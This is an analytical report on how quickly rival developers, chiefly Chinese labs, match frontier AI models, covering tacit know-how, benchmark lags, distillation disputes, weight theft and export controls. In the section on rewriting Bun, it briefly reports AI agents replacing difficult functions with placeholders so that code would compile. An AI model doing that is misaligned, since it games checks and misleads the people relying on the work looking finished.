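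Faults also show up sooner in model training than in chipmaking. A chip engineer may wait two or three months for the final result of a change. Hugging Face's engineers could test an idea in a day and a half, and they noticed the fault in their main run after about two days of steady training.

### Experience that needs chips

A newcomer cannot download experience with large training runs. Hugging Face's engineers call training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and say that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. They cite DeepSeek and the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba as examples. Successful teams also tend to have more money and chips, so their success does not show how much practice helped.

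Developers learn from training runs, which use computing power even when they fail. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding all earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A rival with only enough chips for one large run would have to guess at choices that DeepSeek could test. Controls on chips therefore limit what a developer learns as well as what it can train, much as controls on chipmaking machines limit the experience a fab can gain.

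Some ideas may also be worth more to developers with more chips. To measure this, suppose a developer needs an amount of computing C to reach some level of performance with an old method. With a new method it needs only

C / f(C)

If f(C) is 10 at every scale, the new method cuts everyone's computing needs to a tenth. If f(C) grows with C, the largest developers gain the most.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this measure to investigate an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. At small scale, the changes they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the changes they didn't test added a further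 gain of less than tenfold.

They then compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 and got a factor of about 77.

The other gain that depended on scale came from correcting a rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data. OpenAI researchers published the original rule in 2020, and DeepMind researchers published a better one in 2022. Later work traced the original error partly to experiments on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the corrected rule together account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. They conclude that algorithmic progress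 has helped developers with large amounts of computing more than it has helped small ones.

That conclusion rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the other improvements tested seemed to help small and large models about equally. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, which has become much more important since then and can improve a model at comparatively low cost.

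Both ideas that depended on scale were public, so a developer without many chips could know all about them and still gain less from them. It might also fail to recognise the next such idea. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes advances that depend on computing from those that do not, and warns that the main benefits of the first kind may appear only at larger scales. It also suggests that if the supply of hardware stopped growing, researchers would concentrate on improvements that work without more of it. Export controls may push Chinese developers the same way. DeepSeek's recent savings fit this explanation, though every developer wants cheaper models.

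### Portable ideas or accumulated practice

On one view, the know-how of frontier training is a small set of ideas that soon become widely known. A podcast episode hosted by Schneider discussed how the "secret sauce" of the top laboratories ends up in newsletters. Meta's OPT-175B is good evidence for this view. Meta's engineers largely followed the settings in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and when tested without examples, their model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. By contrast, Collins found nobody who had built a TEA laser from written sources alone. But Meta's engineers had already trained several large models, and they finished more than a year and a half after OpenAI published its paper.

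On the other view, frontier training depends on an organisation's accumulated practice, including its record of failures, its tools and its staff's sense of which warnings to take seriously. When the loss on an early attempt at SmolLM3 looked unusually noisy, the engineers remembered a similar bug from a few years before and knew where to look, which helped them recover quickly. But their experience had not stopped them from starting the run with an untested data-loading program and a faulty way of splitting the model across chips.

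The first view probably describes how a follower reaches a level that others have documented, and the second how a developer goes beyond it and meets problems nobody has written about. Developers also gain experience faster in AI than in lithography, because a large training run takes weeks or months, while a new generation of lithography machines takes years.

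## How quickly rivals have matched frontier models

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, a far shorter lag than the 10 to 15 years that ASML's chief executive gave for advanced chip technology. The AI estimates vary partly because researchers measure the lag differently. A short lag is ambiguous because a rival may have caught up by training its own engineers or by copying a finished model.

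### How to measure the lag

Researchers usually take a follower's new model, find the earliest model from a leader that performed as well, and count the months between their releases. They may compare scores on a single test, called a benchmark, or on an index that combines many benchmarks.

GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters. The Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with closed models on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, used a wide set of tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking skills.

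| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has few such simulations, so it treats the result as weaker evidence. But a model that handles short tasks and stalls on long ones may really be further behind at useful work.

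Developers release models at intervals, so a follower's score often matches none of the leader's. Suppose a leader releases a model that scores 50 in January and another that scores 60 in July, and a follower releases one that scores 55 in September. The follower's lag is two months if measured from the July model, but eight months if measured from the January model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's results and compare the lines. The estimated lag also depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* reports that Epoch AI's index gives a noticeably different history from the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap seems to collapse at the end.

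A gap in scores is also different from a gap in time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap had "effectively closed", since the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. Converting that lead into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the frontier on its index. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at that pace. The four-month and 8-point gaps can both be right if the leaders passed the followers' level recently and then improved faster than usual.

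Public benchmarks can make a trailing model look closer to the frontier than it is. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test that CAISI wrote. *How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Some developers may tune their models to public tests, and test questions can also get into the training data by accident. The private tests may just be harder, though, and easy tests hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a school mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on CAISI's private coding test they scored 42 and 78 percent.

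Release dates don't show how long a leader has had a model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that the leading developers use models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Comparing release dates therefore makes a follower that publishes its models as soon as they are ready look closer to the frontier than it is. The release date is the right one for judging what a hacker can download, but the date training finished is better for measuring how long it takes to acquire the know-how. Developers seldom publish that date.

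### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier studied how long other developers took to match it. Meta's OPT-175B, the clearest attempt at a replica, came out two years after GPT-3. Cottier concluded that the largest obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by getting expertise in machine learning and engineering.

However, DeepMind had trained a stronger model, Gopher, by the end of 2020 and announced it a year later. An experienced laboratory with plenty of chips therefore needed about seven months. Meta's two years include the time before it decided to make a replica, so they are a poor measure of how hard the work was.

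GPT-4 was harder to match. More than a year after OpenAI finished training it, a guest told ChinaTalk that no open model came close and that the gap was growing. The guest expected the large labs to pull further ahead with research they no longer published.

The next advance spread much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Several other developers also produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

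Knowing that something is possible probably helped here, as it helped France after Britain tested an atomic bomb. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with only a rough public description of its design. The team's system scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original, so it still lacked some of what made DeepMind's version better.

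DeepSeek did not stay as close to the frontier as it was with R1, which many people took as a sign that China had caught up. On Epoch AI's index, the May 2025 version of R1 scored about level with o1, which had been fully released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was more than seven months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself put V4, from April 2026, three to six months behind. CAISI tested V4 and estimated about eight months. The index scores have wide margins of error, so these figures don't prove that DeepSeek was falling further behind, but they give no sign that it was catching up.

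### The gap in 2026

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with a gap of between 4 and 14 months.

The gap for open-weight models from any country was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent figures for particular skills. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture. In October, the best of them, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. AISI had found hacking lags of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, the October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown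 again.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, caused the most excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and similar coding work on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Such votes measure which answers people like, and developers can train for that. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on the same site with a special chat version of Llama 4, but the version it released ranked far lower.

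Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models on government tests of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for those models. In 41 tests of writing attacks on a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. But Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older.

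In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall. He thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in the initial large training run. He also said that the lag had shortened, but that each month now contained more progress. If so, a constant six-month lag would mean a widening gap in capabilities.

### Staff and chips in three contrasting cases

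None of these lags shows how much of the delay is due to missing know-how. Some developers have had plenty of chips and others very few, so comparing them helps a little. The figures in this table come from Epoch AI, which calls its estimates of computing for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
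| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | Unknown | 155 |

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and staffed it with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs. In 2024 the company installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. In July 2025 its Grok 4 matched the score OpenAI's o3 had reached three months earlier. A new company can therefore get close to the frontier in about two years if it can hire experienced people and buy an enormous number of chips.

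Because xAI had both, we can't tell from its success which mattered more. The computing figures suggest that chips alone were not enough. If the estimates are roughly right, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing as GPT-5 and scored no better. Epoch AI thinks xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size. OpenAI may have had better methods, or xAI may have chosen to use more chips to save time.

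Meta is a better test of know-how because it already had chips. It also had years of practice, including training Llama 3. Yet Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. That summer it set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. The laboratory released Muse Spark in April 2026, with a score that closed models had first reached two months earlier.

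Meta's recovery suggests that experienced recruits can make a large difference to a company with plenty of computing power. But Meta also changed its leaders and bought more chips, and it might have improved anyway after doing badly. Llama 4 doesn't prove that Meta's staff lacked skill, either. Bad management can waste know-how, as Hymans argued about nuclear programmes, and the same people might have done better with clearer goals or more time.

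Chinese developers have had skilled staff but few chips. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Even so, a Moonshot model came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using perhaps a tenth as much computing. This comparison overstates Moonshot's efficiency, because methods improve and become public, so a later model should need less computing. It also leaves out the computing each company spent on experiments.

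Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes an analyst who thinks a chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to find methods that need less computing power. They made one of the most computationally demanding calculations in a language model about ten times simpler, whereas American developers had at first just used more chips.

Epoch AI doubts that skill can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A new technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and most techniques help both. OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, can read each other's papers equally easily. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests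 that they can't simply copy other labs' methods.

Hiring also tends to favour the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China attracted retired ASML engineers to its lithography project, but a young researcher at a leading AI company has less reason to leave.

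These cases suggest that companies need both experienced staff and chips to compete at the frontier, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Any more exact estimate of how much each contributes would be guesswork, because outsiders can't see a company's internal experiments or count its skilled staff.

### Open weights and stolen weights

A company in a country with no frontier developer can download and run GLM-5.3, which puts the models it can use about as far behind the frontier as Z.ai's. It can also adapt the model with far fewer chips than the original training required. The best open models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, so downloading them helps everyone else more than the leading Chinese laboratories, which are already at that level.

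The route depends on developers continuing to publish their models' weights. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models, but Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights. Alibaba keeps its best models closed too. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek released R1. If the strongest open developers stopped publishing, everyone would keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no more.

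Delaney and Acharya argue that to reach the frontier by theft, a rival would have to steal a model before its release, when it might be months ahead of anything on sale. They think stealing a model could be far more attractive than training one, since a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion in 2025 and needed chips that export controls restrict.

The security incidents that Delaney and Acharya describe involved other kinds of loss. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned something about how its researchers design models, but did not obtain a model. In 2025 an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's models, and anyone who used that access could have run the models without having a copy. Delaney and Acharya also note that Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as meeting the second of five levels defined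 by RAND. Only the fifth level is meant to stop the most capable attackers.

A stolen model immediately starts to fall behind the frontier. If the frontier keeps advancing as fast as it has since 2024, then seven months after stealing the world's best model, a thief would be seven months behind, unless the thief used the model to help build its successor.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is the most disputed route. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that it means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the leading American developers, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the new model's gains depend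 on how many outputs its developer can get and how much computing power the developer has for training.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accused outsiders of extracting their models' abilities. Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In April, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

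The most official accusation came in September from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop. They also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate what its V3 model cost to train, Osmonbekov reports. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own scientific work.

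Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. An American official who knew about the meeting said Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because if distillation explains most of China's progress, American companies have lost less of their technical lead than it seems and Chinese engineers deserve less credit.

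Evidence on how much capability passes across is patchy. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Epoch AI compares their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Large copy | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Small copy | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

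The small copy kept most of R1's mathematical ability but less than half of its score in science. So a rival's model may seem to have caught up on one benchmark and still be well behind on another.

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens of data, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude if Anthropic's accusation is accurate. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a broad level of capability with several times less computing, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing without closing it. The developer would still need its own system for training a model by trial and error, and would depend on the leaders selling access to their best models.

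Thezvi called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why the model was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. That is plausible, since copying some of a model's skills need not transfer the others. But a developer with few chips and a strong interest in web design might get similar results without distillation.

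### Having a model and making the next one

Distillation is between copying a finished model and being able to make the next one, because the developer trains its own model but does so partly on a competitor's outputs. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had themselves used answers from o1, warned that relying too much on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

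Chinese developers can clearly do more than copy a frontier model once. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have each released a series of models that stayed within months of the frontier as it advanced, and they must have built up a good deal of know-how by doing so. But throughout that period they could also query the leading American models and rent Nvidia chips in other countries, so the record does not show how well they would do without either.

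The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next large model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. New American limits on overseas computing could delay the release until 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but people familiar with its plans said the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas chips.

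If better safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, Z.ai had been using distillation to work faster than its own know-how allowed. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and a company with a late model may prefer to blame its rivals. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that same week. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match the performance of models three or four times as large. If private tests confirm this, Z.ai's engineers can still improve their models when they can't build a larger one.

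Chinese developers are losing access to American models and overseas chips at about the same time, so if they fall further behind in 2027, either loss could be the cause. If they stay six or seven months behind, that would be the strongest evidence so far that they have the know-how to make frontier models themselves.

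## Whether AI can supply the missing experience

Engineers at ASML, SMIC and DeepSeek gained most of their experience by doing the work themselves. An AI system that has learned from the records of thousands of experts, or that can run its own trials day and night, might give a newcomer in weeks what used to take years of practice. If so, forecasts that assume China will need as long as ASML did give dates that are too late.

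### Recall, diagnosis and experiment

AI could replace experience in three ways. It could recall what somebody has written down, which requires only text. It could diagnose faults from measurements, which requires data that chipmakers and toolmakers mostly keep secret. Or it could run experiments and learn from the results, which requires equipment, materials and time.

An AI model's recall helps with the simplest kind of tacit knowledge, which is what nobody thought to tell the newcomer, as long as someone wrote it down. An engineer no longer has to find the one thesis or forum post that mentions a problem. But the published articles on the TEA laser left out the importance of a short wire, so a model trained on them would have had to work it out from physics.

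*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. AI may therefore save less time on the specialised problems where a follower most needs help.

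### Rewriting software that already works

Some of the largest measured gains come from software. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, as he recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot agent, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

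| | Bun | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| People | One engineer supervising | About three weeks of one engineer's time, with a team behind him |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

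The estimates in the last row are guesses by the engineers who ran the projects. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used. Even if he overestimated the time a team would have needed by a factor of five, the agents finished much faster.

Sumner contributed his own experience. Translating a similar program by hand when he started Bun had taught him to convert everything at once instead of piece by piece. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing how to translate common patterns, and the model turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. When some agents later replaced difficult functions with placeholders to get code to compile, he changed their instructions to stop this. So AI multiplied the effect of one expert's know-how, and part of the project was codifying that know-how very quickly.

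Both projects also had a working original, which a rival usually lacks. Bun's existing tests ran more than a million checks on the new version. Engineer's Codex points out that an old program acts as a specification for the new one, although agents tend to miss the old one's hidden behaviour. Sumner found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but worked differently.

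Intel had the same advantage when it copied its own factories, because engineers could compare every measurement with a production line that already worked. A company building its first EUV machine can't make that comparison, so the rewrites are poor evidence that AI could quickly reproduce a product from the outside. But they suggest that stolen code has become more valuable, because a rival with a leading AI company's training software could probably adapt it to different chips much faster than before.

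### Training models and doing research

AI agents can now do some model-training work on their own. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that turned a raw 4-billion-parameter model into an assistant. In 104 hours, their assistant matched the average performance of the one that Alibaba, the model's developer, had made from the same model. The agents used public data and could not learn from another model's answers.

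The agents did this by recombining known methods, and Alibaba had released its version in 2025. The result therefore shows that AI can help a follower reach a level others have already documented. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, and some of their problems appear only at that scale.

Written experience makes agents better at this work. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned the lessons of human engineers into explicit rules and routines for planning, preparing data, training and testing. These raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open model, from 12.1 to 19.6 on a test of how well agents improve small models, with one chip and ten hours for each attempt. A follower can copy such routines as easily as any other file, and they help a model that is not at the frontier.

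Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and additional money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

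Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and did not fundamentally change their approach after that. When automated reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Hugging Face's engineers showed the judgment these agents lacked by stopping a month-long training run and starting again.

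Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work. But repeating one test with another company's model produced nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, so this weakness may not last.

### Chip design and faults in the factory

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google's AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours. Other researchers disputed whether it did better than existing software. Faster layout also doesn't help a fab that can't make the chip.

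AI can also recognise defect patterns. Wu, Jang and Chen (2015) trained a program on maps of bad chips from real factories, and it identified the pattern correctly more than 90% of the time. But an engineer who knows that the bad chips form a ring still has to find which of a thousand manufacturing steps caused the ring.

Agents are weaker at finding causes. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to explain scientific data. The best agent scored 22.7 points below a reference explanation on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Written scientific guidance cut the time two Chinese models needed by 10 to 18 percent but did not reliably improve their explanations. The routines in Yu and colleagues' test did raise scores, perhaps because those agents could measure their progress.

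An experiment by the American toolmaker Lam Research is closer to a process engineer's daily work. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues had engineers and algorithms compete to find good settings for a simulated etching process as cheaply as possible. The engineers did better at the start, when they had little data and many possible settings to try. The algorithms were much cheaper for the final adjustments. When an expert began the work and an algorithm finished it, reaching the target cost half as much as with engineers alone.

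These were optimisation programs without the general knowledge of a modern language model, so newer systems may be better at the early stage. In this test, though, AI was most useful to a company that already had an expert.

An AI system that chooses its own experiments can also keep testing the wrong things. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) examines systems that prefer simple models and run experiments where those models make different predictions. In a test with only three variables, this sensible strategy could lead a system to keep refining a model that lacked something important. The proposed remedy is to spread early experiments widely and then concentrate on unexpected results. That would be expensive in a fab, where the important variable might be the length of a cooling hose.

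### When testing sets the pace

AI can propose ideas faster than people can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

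Laboratory automation has not removed this bottleneck. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that robots can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Advanced fabs are already highly automated, but a wafer still takes months to go through one.

A simple formula shows how much this matters:

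total time = N × (w + a)

N is the number of rounds of testing, w is the time wafers spend in the fab each round, and a is the time engineers take to analyse the results and choose the next change. Suppose a fab needs eight rounds, each with 75 days of processing and 15 days of analysis. The total is 720 days. If AI cuts the analysis to one day per round, the total falls to 608 days. If AI also chooses changes well enough that the fab needs only four rounds, the total falls to 304 days.

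Real fabs test many changes at once and can shorten some tests, so the numbers are only illustrative. But when tests are slow, AI saves far more time by reducing the number of experiments than by thinking faster. Better simulation could also reduce that number, although engineers need measurements from real machines to make a simulation accurate. Even with a perfect simulation of a lithography machine, they would have to run the finished machine for months to see whether it was reliable.

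### The dispute over compressing tacit knowledge

Some researchers expect AI to remove much of the barrier. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could automate the transfer of tacit knowledge. In the worst case, they write, frontier systems might rival teams of specialists within a few years. Montgomery expects states to struggle to adopt new technologies, as they did in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that his historical cases mostly involved hardware, and that states probably have people who know how to use general-purpose AI because it is already widely used commercially.

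Their reply deals with the skill needed to use AI, but a state must also build and test things in the physical world. They use a mathematical model to explore what would happen if AI's help grew quickly, and it does not measure how much AI helps now.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. Their evidence on open-ended research is the test with the two rejected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run that test, so it is not independent support for their view.

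*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) gives a small example of the organisational problem. Three teams working under time pressure found that AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it together. They logged 33 exchanges with AI, marked one as accepted and recorded no decision on 27. Sumner avoided much of this problem because other agents and automatic tests checked most of the code.

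The distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks isn't enough to predict what will happen in chipmaking. A fab has an unusually clear measure of success, its yield, but has to wait a long time for the result. In AI research, small experiments give quick results, but engineers need judgment to decide whether those results will hold for a large model. AI may therefore be limited by slow tests in chipmaking and by poor judgment in AI research, and better models would help more with judgment than with slow tests.

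A further objection is that AI systems do not make discoveries alone. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports the view that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. This is close to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. The objection is stronger for lithography, where thousands of companies must adjust their parts to one another, than for a software project that one engineer can supervise.

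### Who gains more

Followers probably gain more than leaders from AI's recall, because a leader's staff already know most of what a model could tell them about their own work. A follower's AI is also only slightly worse, since followers lag much less in models than in chipmaking. A Chinese lithography engineer using AI from six months ago gets nearly the same help as an engineer at ASML. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

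Leaders have the advantage in diagnosis because they have more data. TSMC can train a system on measurements from its own production lines, and ASML on service records from machines in its customers' fabs. A follower has fewer records, and they come from worse machines. The Shenzhen project's films of graduates taking components apart might help train an AI system, but they don't show how a complete machine behaves after months of use.

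Training AI on a company's records also creates a new risk for the leader. The resulting model would contain some of the experience of thousands of engineers in a single file, which a thief could copy.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Agents of this kind need chips both to run and to test their ideas, so developers with more chips can run more agents and more experiments. Chinese developers have far fewer chips. AI could therefore help followers reach today's frontier sooner while also helping the leaders move the frontier further ahead.

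## How export controls act on know-how

American export controls restrict information, advice and repairs as well as shipments of machines and chips. Engineers usually rely on such help to learn a process that no document fully explains, so the rules deprive Chinese fabs of some of their best teachers. The rules also push those fabs to buy from Chinese toolmakers, who then get the practice they lacked.

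### The rule for each channel

The main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations, treat the information needed to develop, make or repair a controlled item much like the item itself. A company that emails an advanced process recipe to a Chinese fab may need a licence, and so may an engineer who explains it by phone. The rules exempt published information, such as the ideas in a published paper on training AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. That May the Trump administration said it would repeal the rule and not enforce it.

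**Foreign nationals in the United States.** An engineer can also learn a controlled process without leaving the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese employee who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to China, called a *deemed export*. The rule is decades old, but Washington's October 2022 licence requirements for AI chips and chipmaking machines exclude deemed exports. A Chinese engineer can therefore learn a good deal about AI chips at an American company. The law still forbids the engineer to pass controlled technology to a Chinese employer later, but this is hard to enforce when the engineer carries the knowledge in memory.

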